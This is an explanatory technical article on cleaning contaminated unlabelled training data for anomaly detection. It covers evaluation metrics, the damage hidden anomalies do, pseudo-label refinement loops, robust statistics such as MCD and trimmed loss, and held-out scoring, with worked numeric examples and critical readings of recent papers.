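# Using pseudo-labels to find and remove anomalies from unlabelled training data

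## Training an anomaly detector on data that already contain anomalies

Anomaly detection finds the few examples in a dataset that do not fit with the rest, such as a fraudulent card payment or a cracked part on a production line. Anomalies are rare and new kinds keep appearing, so practitioners can seldom collect enough labelled ones to train an ordinary classifier. Instead, they usually train a model on normal examples alone and flag whatever does not resemble them.

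Training an anomaly detector only on normal data requires someone to confirm that the training set contains no anomalies, which nobody does for large datasets. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of card fraud, where investigators have time to check only a small share of payments and the bank records the rest as normal, including any undetected fraud. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) mentions archives of medical images that already contain cancers. One response, called refinement, is to let a model guess which training examples are anomalous, remove them, and train again on the rest. The case for refinement depends partly on how much harm the hidden anomalies do.

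### Scores, thresholds and metrics

A bank might record the amount, the hour, and the distance from the cardholder's home for each card payment. An anomaly detector turns these numbers into a single anomaly score, which is higher for payments that look less normal. One of the oldest scores is the average distance from a payment to the k most similar payments in the training set. The bank picks a threshold and investigates every payment that scores above it.

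A one-class classifier is an anomaly detector trained on examples assumed to be normal. It flags whatever lies far from them. Some one-class classifiers draw a boundary around the training data. Another, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map the training examples close to a single point and uses an example's distance from that point as its anomaly score.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 payments, three of them fraudulent, and sorting by score puts the frauds 1st, 3rd and 10th. There are three common ways to grade this ranking.

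AUC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example. Here there are 3 × 997 = 2,991 pairs of a fraud and a normal payment. The detector orders eight of them wrongly, because one normal payment ranks above the fraud in third place and seven rank above the fraud in tenth, so the AUC is 2,983/2,991 ≈ 0.997. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. Many papers report AUC multiplied by 100.

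To compute average precision, we go down the ranking and, at each fraud, calculate the share of payments so far that were frauds. These shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and their mean is 0.66.

F1 needs a threshold. If the bank investigates the top five payments, it finds two frauds, so its precision is 2/5 and its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.5 here.

The same ranking scores 0.997, 0.66 or 0.5, depending on the metric. The gap between AUC and average precision widens as anomalies get rarer. With ten times as many normal payments, spread in the same way, the AUC stays at 0.997 and the average precision falls to 0.40. Taking the mean of average precision over datasets with different anomaly rates therefore weights the datasets very unevenly, as Bershtman and Cohen warn. F1 has a different weakness. It depends on a threshold, which people often choose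 using labels that a bank in this position would not have.

### What hidden anomalies do to a detector

The contamination ratio is the true fraction of anomalies in the unlabelled training set. The assumed ratio is the fraction given to a method or estimated by it, and the two can differ considerably. Blind training, a term from Qiu and colleagues, means training as if every example were normal.

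Blind training sometimes does no damage at all. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, write the training data as a mixture. Let n(x) be the density of normal payments around a point x, a(x) the density of anomalous ones, and ε the contamination ratio. The training data then have density

p(x) = (1 − ε)·n(x) + ε·a(x).

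A detector that gives high scores to sparse regions should rank payments by n, the density of normal payments. Training on contaminated data as if it were all normal makes the detector rank them by p, the density of the whole mixture. If the anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space, their density a(x) is constant and p ranks payments in the same order as n. Clustered anomalies can change that order. A thief who tests stolen cards with hundreds of nearly identical one-dollar purchases creates a small dense cluster, where ε·a(x), the anomalies' contribution to p, can easily exceed the density around a legitimate but unusual purchase. The detector then gives the next one-dollar test a low score.

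Bershtman and Cohen measured the cost on the 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, a standard benchmark. In their clean condition the training set holds normal examples only. In their contaminated condition it is a random 70% of everything, with anomalies at whatever rate the dataset has. These are mean AUCs, times 100:

| Detector | What the score measures | Clean training set | Contaminated training set |
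|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | distance to the closest training examples | 85.1 | 73.9 |
| Local outlier factor | how sparse an example's surroundings are, relative to its neighbours' | 82.9 | 65.4 |
| Deep SVDD | distance from a fixed centre, after a trained network has mapped the example | 74.7 | 70.9 |
| Isolation Forest | how few random splits separate an example from the rest | 79.6 | 76.4 |

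The neighbour-based detectors, which are the best of these on clean data, lose the most. Each of their scores depends on only a few nearby training examples, which can all be hidden anomalies. In http, a dataset of web connections, only 0.39% of examples are anomalous, yet after contaminated training the nearest-neighbour detector's AUC is 1.6 out of 100, so it ranks nearly every attack as *more* normal than nearly every legitimate connection. Isolation Forest scores 100.0 on the same data. The likely reason is that the training set of about 7,000 examples contains some 27 attacks, and if they resemble one another, each has plenty of close neighbours. Isolation Forest probably avoids this because by default it builds each tree from 256 random examples, of which only about one is an attack.

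The two conditions in the table use different test sets, because the clean condition keeps every anomaly for testing. This should matter little for the four detectors shown, which score each example against the training set alone. It clearly matters for two other detectors, which compute part of their statistics over the test batch. They do about ten points better in the contaminated condition, and contamination is very unlikely to be the reason.

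In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on normal sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed, then added recorded attack readings amounting to 1% of the training set while keeping the test set fixed. The F1 of local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to about 0.398. Isolation Forest had the second-lowest F1 on clean data, 0.733, but its score barely changed, so it ended up well ahead of local outlier factor. The set-up probably explains part of local outlier factor's drop. The random split can divide readings taken moments apart between the training and test sets, so some injected attacks may be near-copies of test attacks, which is about the worst case for a neighbour-based detector.

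Detection also gets worse with contamination in other kinds of data. *ContraLog* (2026), a detector for log files, loses only a moderate amount of performance when up to 2% of its training sequences are abnormal, but its F1 falls to 62.12% at 5%. For factory images, Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, found that PaDiM, a widely used detector, had an AUC of 0.694 at 10% contamination and 0.497, about chance, at 20%. They contaminated the training data with noisy versions of defects from the test set, so these figures too may be pessimistic.

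### Pseudo-labels and self-training

A pseudo-label is a model's guess at a label, used as if it were true. Scudder (1965) studied the idea before it had that name, in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*. He analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern in noise, first with a teacher telling it when the pattern was present, then with its own output in place of the teacher. The machine converges to the optimal detector only with the teacher, but Scudder concluded that in any practical case it does almost as well without one.

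Later work reintroduced some labelled data. In self-training, as *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) describes it, one trains a classifier on a small labelled set, uses it to label part of the unlabelled data, adds those examples to the training set and trains again. The method had a revival in the 1990s, mostly for classifying text, where documents were cheap to collect but expensive to label. Labelling only part of the data in each round is essential. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the classifier labels everything at once, retraining produces a classifier that performs like the first one. The standard fix is to accept only the labels the classifier is most confident about, either those above a fixed threshold or a proportion that grows each round.

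The term "pseudo-label" dates to a 2013 paper by Lee, according to *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022). Pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold later became a standard component of semi-supervised deep learning, according to *CLS* (2022). The 2006 textbook chapter noted that it was often unclear what self-training was doing, and the 2022 paper on linear classifiers still describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood. The textbook also warns that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when the classifier's assumptions about the data are wrong.

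Refinement uses the same loop as self-training. One difference is that self-training starts from at least a few true labels, while refinement has none. It usually starts with one or more blindly trained detectors, fitted to the same data it has to clean. In this respect it is closer to Scudder's untaught machine than to standard self-training.

Refinement uses pseudo-labels mainly to remove examples from the training data, whereas self-training uses them to add examples. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (Yoon, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) uses an ensemble of one-class classifiers and keeps only the examples that every classifier labels normal. Qiu and colleagues argue that suspected anomalies carry useful information, and train against them instead of removing them. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) removes suspected anomalies before any detector is trained,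 so any detector can use the cleaned data, and it doesn't need the contamination ratio.

A wrong pseudo-label has different effects when it is used to discard examples than when it is used for self-training. If refinement labels an anomaly as normal, the anomaly stays in the training set, as it would have without refinement. If it labels a normal example as anomalous, the training set loses that example. In self-training, a wrong pseudo-label enters the training set, and the next classifier learns from it.

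### Three neighbouring problems

Contaminated anomaly-detection data resemble data with noisy class labels, but the labelling errors all run one way. When some cats in a photo collection are labelled "dog" and some dogs are labelled "cat", the learner still has plenty of correctly labelled examples of both, so a wrong label usually clashes with the labels of similar photos. In a contaminated anomaly-detection set, every example has the same nominal label, "normal", so there are no correctly labelled frauds for a mislabelled fraud to resemble. Das and Bhuyan make the related point that the usual remedies for noisy labels were not designed for anomaly detection. Some tools do carry over, such as using several classifiers to verify one another's labels.

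A bank may also have a file of confirmed frauds alongside its unlabelled payments. Researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled data, where "positive" means anomalous. This is much easier than having no labels. Das and Bhuyan's method, for instance, uses ten labelled defects for each product category. The model can learn from even a few such examples what some real anomalies look like, and the bank can use them to check a threshold.

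The remaining related method corrects a detector's scores instead of changing its training data. Patra and Ben Taieb start with a detector that was trained on contaminated data as if the data were clean. When new examples arrive, they adjust its scores using a second source, such as a general-purpose model trained on images and text. This doesn't require the original training data, so a company could use it on a detector bought from someone else. The result is limited by the quality of the second source, and in some of their experiments, where that source was much weaker than the detector, the correction made detection worse.

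### The argument for refinement

The reasoning behind refinement needs three premises:

1. Anomalies are few.
2. A detector trained on them still scores them higher than normal examples.
3. Losing some normal examples costs little.

If all three conditions hold, the highest-scoring examples contain far more than their share of the anomalies. Removing them leaves a cleaner training set, so the retrained detector separates normal examples from anomalies better, and another round may improve the separation further.

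Anomalies are often a small share of the data. Patra and Ben Taieb report that the median anomaly rate across 57 benchmark datasets is 5%, and that nearly 70% of the datasets are below 10%. When anomalies are scarce, the normal majority should dominate the fit, an expectation called "inlier priority". But eight of the 47 datasets that Bershtman and Cohen used have anomaly rates above 30%, including Pima, a table of patients in which the "anomalies" are the people with diabetes. It is debatable whether a third of a dataset should count as anomalous, but a method that assumes a 5% rate will leave most of these anomalies in the training data.

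Anomalies don't always score high even when they are rare, as in the http dataset, where they made up well under 1% of the examples. If a nearest-neighbour detector ranked its own training examples as badly as it ranked the test set, dropping the top scorers would remove legitimate connections, keep the attacks, and leave the contamination ratio slightly higher than before. Detectors typically do better than this. When Bershtman and Cohen scored each training example by its distance from its nearest neighbours, using features from a pretrained model, the AUC for finding the hidden anomalies was 76.7. This is well above chance, but in nearly a quarter of pairs of one anomaly and one normal example, the normal example scored higher.

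The effect of losing normal examples is the hardest to judge in advance, because refinement removes many of them. Yoon and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 6% anomalies, their method dropped 80% of the anomalies (the filter recall), but only 28.2% of the examples it dropped were anomalies (the filter precision). At those rates, it would drop about 170 of every 1,000 training examples, of which 48 would be anomalies and 122 normal. This would lower the contamination ratio from 6% to about 1.4%, but remove 13% of the normal data.

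Those 122 are the normal examples that looked most like anomalies, so removing them does more harm than removing a random sample, which would affect few detectors. In the bank's case, they would include a honeymooner's first purchase abroad and a pensioner's first car purchase in twenty years. A detector retrained without them will give such payments higher anomaly scores than before, and investigators will spend their time checking legitimate payments.

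## How a detector scores and drops its own training examples

The simplest form of refinement needs only a detector and the unlabelled data:

1. Train the detector on everything.
2. Use it to score every training example.
3. Drop the examples with the highest scores.
4. Train again on the rest, and repeat from step 2.

### The loop on seven numbers

Suppose the normal examples are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the one anomaly is 20. The detector is the mean of its training set, and an example's anomaly score is its distance from that mean. The loop drops one example per round.

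| Value | Score in round 1 (mean 2.86) | Score in round 2 (mean 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 7.86 | 5 |
| −3 | 5.86 | 3 |
| −1 | 3.86 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 5 |
| 20 | 17.14 | (already dropped) |

The anomaly pulls the mean from 0 to 2.86, but it still has by far the highest score. The loop drops it, and the mean goes back to 0, the true centre of the normal examples.

Refinement improves how the detector ranks new data. Before refinement, a new value of 10 scores 7.14 and the normal example −5 scores 7.86, so the detector ranks 10 as more normal than −5. After refinement, 10 scores 10 and no normal example scores above 5.

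This works because a lone anomaly among seven examples moves the mean by only a seventh of the anomaly's distance from the mean of the other six. Several anomalies close together would move the mean further, possibly far enough that the detector misses them, which is called masking.

From round 2 on, a loop that always drops one example does harm, because only normal examples remain. In round 2 it must drop 5 or −5. If it drops 5, the mean moves to −1, and −5 and 3 tie to be dropped next.

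One fix is a stopping rule. *Self-Supervised Iterative Refinement for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Quality Control* (Aqeel, Sharifi and colleagues, 2024) drops the highest-scoring image only if its score exceeds some multiple of the median score, then retrains and repeats. In the example, the highest score in round 1 is 17.14, which is 4.4 times the median of 3.86, while the highest in round 2 is 1.7 times the median. With a multiplier of 3, the loop would drop the anomaly and then stop. Dropping one image at a time is slow, though. One of the paper's datasets has 246 defective training images, so removing them all would take at least 246 retrainings.

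The other fix is to choose the training set afresh in each round. The loop scores all seven original values every time and keeps the best six. In round 2, the value 20 scores 20, so the loop keeps the same six, and nothing changes from then on. A normal example dropped by mistake can also come back once the detector has improved.

### Why the majority usually wins

Normal examples also outvote anomalies when a neural network trains. At each small training step, the network averages the weight changes that would reduce the loss on each example in a batch. If nine normal examples would each raise a weight by 1 and one anomaly would lower it by 1, the average change is an increase of 0.8, which reduces the loss on the normal examples and increases it on the anomaly.

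Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2019) named this tendency "inlier priority" and measured it in *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network*. They put every unlabelled image through 111 operations, such as rotating it or shuffling its patches, and trained a network to recognise which operation had produced each result. An image gets a high anomaly score if the network classifies its transformed versions with low confidence.

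For a simplified network with one hidden layer and random starting weights, they derived how strongly each group pushes on the weights at the start of training. With N_in normal examples and N_out anomalies,

(expected squared push of the normal group) / (expected squared push of the anomalies) ≈ N_in² / N_out².

If 10% of the examples are anomalies, this ratio is 81, so the normal group pushes about nine times as hard. The full-sized network was too complex for this analysis, but measurements also showed a larger push from the normal group throughout its training.

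The normal examples' stronger combined influence on training doesn't prove that each one benefits more from it. So they also measured how much of the network's actual update pointed in the direction that would have reduced a given example's loss fastest. At the start, this amount was about the same for normal examples and anomalies, but it became clearly larger for the normal ones as training went on.

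The resulting scores separate normal images from anomalies well, even though the network trained on the same images it scored. With 10% anomalies, the AUC was 94.1 on handwritten digits and 83.5 on CIFAR-10. With 20%, it fell to 91.3 and 79.3, as one would expect if the effect depends on normal images outnumbering anomalies. However, the test favours the method, because Wang and colleagues took one class of images as normal and sampled the anomalies from all the other classes. These anomalies had little in common, so they could hardly reinforce one another during training, whereas a hundred near-identical fraudulent payments would all push the network in the same direction.

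Inlier priority was much weaker in autoencoders, which compress an example and then try to reconstruct it. Anomaly detectors often use the reconstruction error as the score. On the same two datasets, an autoencoder reached AUCs of only 68.0 and 55.9. Wang and colleagues explain that every image is its own reconstruction target, so normal images that look different from each other don't push the network's weights in a common direction.

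### Early in training, the gap is wider

A large network can eventually fit the anomalies in its training data too, and its scores then do little to separate them from normal examples. But it usually fits the normal examples first. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) reports epoch-by-epoch results for networks in four settings, including photographs with 40% wrong labels and an unlabelled mixture of digits and pictures of clothing. In all four, the networks did better on the clean examples than on the bad ones, especially in the first epochs.

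Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, proved that, under mild assumptions, a simple autoencoder goes through stages of early training in which it has memorised the normal examples but not the anomalies. The size and duration of this gap depend on the data and the starting weights. The theorem need not conflict with the weak results for autoencoders above, because it covers only certain stages of training, and scoring an autoencoder at another time could easily miss them.

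The best time to score the training set is therefore partway through training. Untrained networks give nearly arbitrary scores, so many methods train on all the data for a few warm-up epochs before they drop anything. Networks that train too long memorise the anomalies. On CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi ran four rounds with early stopping, purely to filter the data, followed by four rounds of full training. When an attacker had planted images in the training set, the early-stopped rounds removed most of them, and the method performed poorly without early stopping. Shen and Sanghavi also restarted the network from random weights in every round, so that a bad early fit was less likely to persist.

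Scoring an example with models that were not trained on it also avoids the problem of memorisation. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber, 2024) compares the errors on an example from models trained on it with the errors from models that were not.

### Older relatives of the loop

Statisticians were using nearly the same loop well before deep learning. The Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD) dates from 1984, and a fast algorithm for it from 1999. MCD looks for the h examples out of n that are most tightly packed, and uses their mean and covariance to describe normal data. With one variable, these are the h values with the smallest variance. With several variables, the determinant of the covariance matrix replaces the variance.

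*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) describes the concentration step at the core of the algorithm. The step takes any h examples, computes their mean and covariance, measures how far each of the n examples is from that mean, scaled by that covariance, and keeps the h closest. The determinant of the new set's covariance is never larger than that of the old set's, and the two are equal only if the mean and covariance haven't changed.

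With the same seven numbers and h = 6, a bad starting choice is −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 20, where 20 is the anomaly. These six have a mean of 4.17 and a variance of 56.8. The six values closest to 4.17 are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, so the step replaces 20 with −5. The variance falls to 11.7, and the next step changes nothing.

Since the determinant can't rise and there are finitely many sets of h examples, the steps must eventually stop. They may stop at a set that isn't the tightest one overall, so the standard remedy is to try many starts. Each start uses one more random example than there are variables, because a small sample is more likely to be free of anomalies. In the example, two random values are both normal with probability 15/21, or 71%, whereas six random values are all normal with probability 1/7, or 14%. The algorithm takes two steps from every start, keeps the ten most promising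 results, and continues only those until they stop.

Hubert and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 59 Italian wines described by 13 chemical measurements. Seven of the wines stand out clearly when judged against the MCD fit, but none do when judged against the ordinary mean and covariance of all 59.

Dropping examples makes the estimate noisier when the data are clean. For two normally distributed variables, an MCD that keeps half of the examples estimates the variances about as precisely as the ordinary formula would from 6% of the data. So, as a final step, practitioners take back every example that lies within a cutoff distance of the fit and recompute the mean and covariance, which raises the 6% to 45.5%.

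Shen and Sanghavi's method extends this idea to any model with a loss. They aim for the trimmed loss, the smallest total loss any model can achieve on any fraction α of the data. Finding it exactly is intractable in general, so they alternate between keeping the fraction α of examples with the lowest current loss and retraining on them. They tested this on unlabelled images with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images like those in its training set. The table shows the percentage of kept images that were clean.

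| Round | 80% digits, 20% clothing | 70% digits, 30% clothing | 70% faces, 30% objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 80.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| 3 | 96.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 99.7 | 91.5 | 82.2 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |

In the first column, round 1 made the training set dirtier. The loop recovered, probably because it chooses from the full dataset every time, so rejected digits can return in later rounds. The method had a good deal of help, since Shen and Sanghavi set α to five percentage points below the true share of clean images.

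Autoencoders also have robust versions, such as the robust deep autoencoder that Zhou and Paffenroth proposed in 2017. It splits the data into a part that the autoencoder can reconstruct and a sparse part that absorbs the anomalies. When Wang and colleagues tested it with 10% anomalies, it beat an ordinary autoencoder by 3.8 points of AUC on digits and 5.0 on clothing, but not on CIFAR-10. Other methods keep the loop but don't remove suspected anomalies outright. Donne, Davis and colleagues (2025), for instance, reduce the weight of these examples from one autoencoder round to the next in *Anomaly Detection under Contaminated Data*.

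### What convergence does and doesn't guarantee

With trimmed loss, retraining on a fixed set of examples can't raise the total loss on that set if training finds the best model. Swapping in the examples with the lowest loss can't raise the total either, so the loop settles at a local optimum, where neither step lowers the loss further. With neural networks this is only approximately true, because training rarely finds the best model and random restarts can raise the loss.

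The loop can converge and still drop the wrong examples. With h = 5, concentration steps on the six normal values alone converge, as the theorem guarantees, but they keep −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3 (or the mirror image) and drop a normal example. This lowers the variance, which is the quantity in the theorem. But the variance is computed without labels, so lowering it doesn't show that the dropped example was an anomaly.

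Shen and Sanghavi proved a stronger result for a narrower case. In linear regression with arbitrary errors in some of the outputs, the distance between the fitted and true parameters at least halves each round, up to a noise term, provided that enough of the data are clean and the loop keeps a smaller fraction of the data than the fraction that is clean. The noise term doesn't vanish even with unlimited data, and the estimate stayed slightly off in their simulations. The theorem also assumes that only the outputs are wrong, whereas in anomaly detection the inputs are the anomalies.

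They also found that when the data come from a mixture of linear relationships, the loop converges to one of them if it starts close enough to it and keeps a smaller fraction of the data than that relationship accounts for. If two relationships account for 60% and 40% of the data and the loop keeps 30%, it can converge to either one, depending on where it starts. In anomaly detection, a loop that starts badly could therefore fit the anomalies and discard the normal data.

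### Filtering with a slowly averaged copy

A recent method filters every batch during training. In *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026) start by training a network to predict the random noise added to an example. The network thereby learns the direction in which the density of the data rises and how steeply it rises. The network's output is small near typical data and large in sparse regions, so the size of the output serves as the anomaly score.

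The amount of noise matters. Too little leaves the network ignorant of the sparse regions, and too much blurs the data. Livernoche and colleagues set it separately for each column of the table, using kurtosis (κ), a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

noise level = 0.5 × (1 + 0.33 × (κ − 3)), limited to between 0.1 and 2.

A normally distributed column has κ = 3 and gets a noise level of 0.5. A column with κ = 6 gets about 1.

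Contaminated data defeat this detector because training pushes the output towards zero around every training example, including the anomalies. To prevent this, Livernoche and colleagues keep a second copy of the network, which they call the teacher. After each training step, the teacher's weights become 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the current network's. Each batch then goes through the following steps:

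1. The teacher scores all the examples in the batch, usually 128.
2. The method drops those that score above the batch's 80th percentile, about 26 of them.
3. The network trains on the remaining 102 or so.
4. The teacher takes its small step towards the network.

The teacher changes slowly, taking about 700 steps to replace half of its weights, or around nine epochs on a dataset of 10,000 examples. Livernoche and colleagues say they use this lag because, if the network filtered its own batches, any examples it scored as anomalous would drop out of training and look more anomalous at the next step. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The ablation experiments they list vary the noise level, the noise formula and the percentile, but none compares the teacher with a network that filters for itself.

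The method also has no warm-up. The teacher starts as a copy of the untrained network, so the examples dropped from the first batches are more or less arbitrary. This probably does little damage, because the method deletes nothing permanently and decides again in every epoch whether to drop each example.

The filter was tested on the 57 ADBench datasets, with the anomalies left in the training data at their natural rate. The table gives means multiplied by 100. Average precision here refers to the area under the precision-recall curve, which is a nearly identical measure.

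| Detector | Average precision, no teacher | Average precision, with teacher | AUC, no teacher | AUC, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, noise set by kurtosis | 18.8 | 34.3 | 60.2 | 70.1 |
| Denoising, one noise level for all columns | 19.4 | 32.1 | 60.4 | 71.0 |
| DDAE, a denoising autoencoder | 22.8 | 31.5 | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| DTE, which estimates how much noise an example contains | 28.1 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
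| MSM, denoising at many noise levels | 17.7 | 16.9 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| MCD | 32.1 | – | 73.0 | – |
| k-nearest neighbours | 23.9 | – | 66.5 | – |

The teacher greatly improves the first three detectors, makes almost no difference to DTE and slightly lowers the average precision of MSM, so the paper's claim that it improves every method of this kind is a little too strong. The best combination has the highest average precision of all the methods tested. MCD comes within about two points of that score and has the highest AUC in the table, though it uses concentration steps from 1999 and no neural network.

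Livernoche and colleagues also say that the filter recovers most of the performance lost to contamination. Their figures don't establish this, because the same detector reached its average precision of 62.7 with clean training data on a test set with a different share of anomalies, which by itself changes average precision. The contaminated training set is a random sample of the whole dataset, drawn with replacement, and the test set is the whole dataset, so many of the test anomalies were also in the training data. This overlapping evaluation suits a user who wants to find the anomalies in an existing dataset, but it is less informative about anomalies that arrive later.

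The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On http, the web connections on which the nearest-neighbour detector failed, the teacher raises average precision from 0.07 to 0.83. It lowers average precision from 0.40 to 0.21 on letter, a dataset of character images, and from 0.50 to 0.22 on backdoor, a dataset of network attacks. A low anomaly rate alone can't explain these losses, because http has the lowest rate of the three. On letter, local outlier factor reaches 0.42, double MCD's score, which suggests that the anomalies lie among the normal examples and are unusual only relative to their neighbours. A filter that drops examples in sparse regions would then mostly remove unusual but normal ones.

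The 80% cutoff came from an ablation that compared 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95%. Average precision was fairly stable between 75% and 85% and highest at 80%. Lower cutoffs dropped too many normal examples, and higher ones let too many anomalies through. The ablation and the final results used labels from the same 57 datasets, which probably inflates the results, though the stability around 80% suggests only slightly.

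Dropping a fixed 20% of examples amounts to assuming that 20% of the data are anomalous. If only 5% are, at most a quarter of the dropped examples can be anomalies. Some anomalies must stay in the training data when they make up more than 20% of it. Livernoche and colleagues say that the gains are smaller where more than 30% of the data are anomalous, and name three datasets. Their results on these datasets only partly support that claim. Average precision rises by 0.16 on magic.gamma, which is about the average gain, and by 0.12 on Pima, but falls by 0.02 on SpamBase. The filter makes training about 3.5 times slower but doesn't slow the scoring of new examples.

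### Watching the first ten epochs

Bopeto, the method in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, also uses early training, but it filters the data only once, after measuring how each example's reconstruction changes over time.

The method trains an ordinary autoencoder on the contaminated data for only ten epochs. After each epoch, it computes the cosine similarity between every example and its reconstruction, which measures how closely their directions match, regardless of their size. It then computes the standard deviation of each example's changes in similarity from one epoch to the next. If one example's similarities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the changes are all 0.1, so the standard deviation is 0. If another's are 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the changes are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, and the standard deviation is 0.24. The second example is more suspicious because the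 autoencoder hasn't found a stable way to reconstruct it.

Every training example is now represented by a single number. Bopeto runs an Isolation Forest on these numbers and drops every example the forest flags. The autoencoder doesn't need to be good, since the signal comes from its instability. Replacing it with two other architectures didn't change the results significantly.

They tested Bopeto with eight detectors on ten datasets: four of network traffic, four of images, one of card payments and one of heart recordings. For each dataset, they trained on 60% of the normal examples plus one of nine increasing amounts of anomalies, up to 41.2% contamination for the heart recordings, and tested on held-out normal examples and anomalies. On average, cleaning improved F1 by 11.2% and accuracy by 7.3%, and it kept at least 90% of the normal examples.

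Most of that gain comes from the simpler detectors. Averaged over the ten datasets, the F1 of local outlier factor rises from 0.23 to 0.50 and that of Isolation Forest from 0.34 to 0.46, while that of the autoencoder rises only from 0.72 to 0.74. Contamination lowers local outlier factor's score a lot, which leaves more room for cleaning to improve it. In some cases cleaning lowers the score. For example, Isolation Forest's F1 on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

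The individual figures deserve some caution. Going by the average scores, cleaning adds 0.12 to local outlier factor's F1 on Kitsune, a network attack dataset, but the same paper lists the difference as 0.58 elsewhere. F1 also depends on a threshold, which the experimenters set using a fifth of the test data.

Bopeto doesn't require the user to supply a contamination ratio. The Isolation Forest's default settings determine the cutoff instead, so Bopeto drops some examples even when the data contain no anomalies. It also separates anomalies from normal examples poorly once contamination passes about 23% and anomalies are no longer rare enough to stand out.

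## Scoring each example with models that were not trained on it

Most of the loops described so far score training examples with a detector trained on those same examples, so they fail if the detector has memorised the anomalies.

A nearest-neighbour detector that scores each value by its distance to the closest value in its training set is the extreme case, because it memorises everything. Every training example is its own closest match, so they all score 0 and the scores give no reason to drop any of them. PatchCore, a popular detector for factory images, has this problem. It cuts each training image into patches, describes every patch with features from a pretrained network, and stores a selection of them. It then scores a new patch by its distance from the nearest stored one. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) point out in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* that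 a defect patch that gets into the memory then serves as an example of what is normal.

Held-out scoring fixes this by scoring each example only with models that were not trained on it. For example, the seven numbers from the previous section can be split into two groups, −5, −1, 3, 20 and −3, 1, 5, with each value scored by its distance to the closest value in the other group. The six normal values each score 2, and the anomaly, 20, scores 15.

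Suppose the data also contains a second anomaly, 21. If it lands in the same half as 20, then 21 scores 16 and 20 scores 15, so both stand out. If it lands in the other half, each is the other's closest match, so both score 1 and look like the two most normal values in the data.

Held-out scoring works if anomalies in different parts of the data don't resemble each other. Splitting the data doesn't make the parts cleaner, since a random half of a dataset with 10% anomalies also has about 10% anomalies. Using more parts gives some protection against similar anomalies. Suppose the data is split into four parts, with one model trained on each, and two of the anomalies are the values 20 and 21. Three models score 20 without having trained on it, and at most one of them trained on 21. At least two models therefore still give 20 a high score, and whether it is removed depends heavily on how the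 method combines the models' results.

### Disjoint subsets and a unanimous vote

Letting classifiers check one another's training labels is an old idea. Brodley and Friedl used it in 1996 to find mislabelled examples in ordinary classification. Yoon and colleagues brought it to anomaly detection without labels in Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat, which they released in 2021 and published in 2022. Their method has two parts: a neural network that turns each image into a list of features, and simple one-class classifiers that work on those features. It alternates between them:

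1. Split the whole training set at random into five disjoint subsets, and fit one classifier to the features of each subset.
2. Score every training image with all five classifiers. Each classifier flags a fixed share of the images, those with the highest scores.
3. Keep only the images that no classifier flagged.
4. Train the feature network further on the kept images, then go back to step 1.

When the network's training loss stops improving, the method filters the data once more and fits a final classifier to the remaining data. The network needs no labels because it learns from a self-supervised task, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated.

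The classifier trained on an image also votes on that image. This does little harm under a unanimous rule, because even if that classifier labels an anomaly normal, as it may well do, a flag from any of the other four is enough to drop it. However, a single flag is also enough to drop a normal image, which helps to explain why most of the images that the method drops are normal.

The scores are only partly held out, because the classifiers train on separate subsets but all use features from the same network, which has trained on every image the filter kept. If that network has memorised an anomaly, all five classifiers could wrongly treat it as normal. Features from a network pretrained on other data avoid this. Cordier, Missaoui and Gutierrez (2022) found in *Data refinement for fully unsupervised visual inspection using pre-trained networks* that detectors with such features were more robust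 to contamination than CutPaste, which learns its features from the training images.

Yoon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous. Their baseline was a strong detector with the same two-part design but no filtering. Its AUC, times 100, was 92.1 with clean training data and 83.6 with 10% anomalies. Refinement raised the AUC with 10% anomalies to 89.9, recovering 6.3 of the 8.5 lost points. The test is fairly easy because the anomalies come from different classes than the normal images, as in the inlier-priority experiments.

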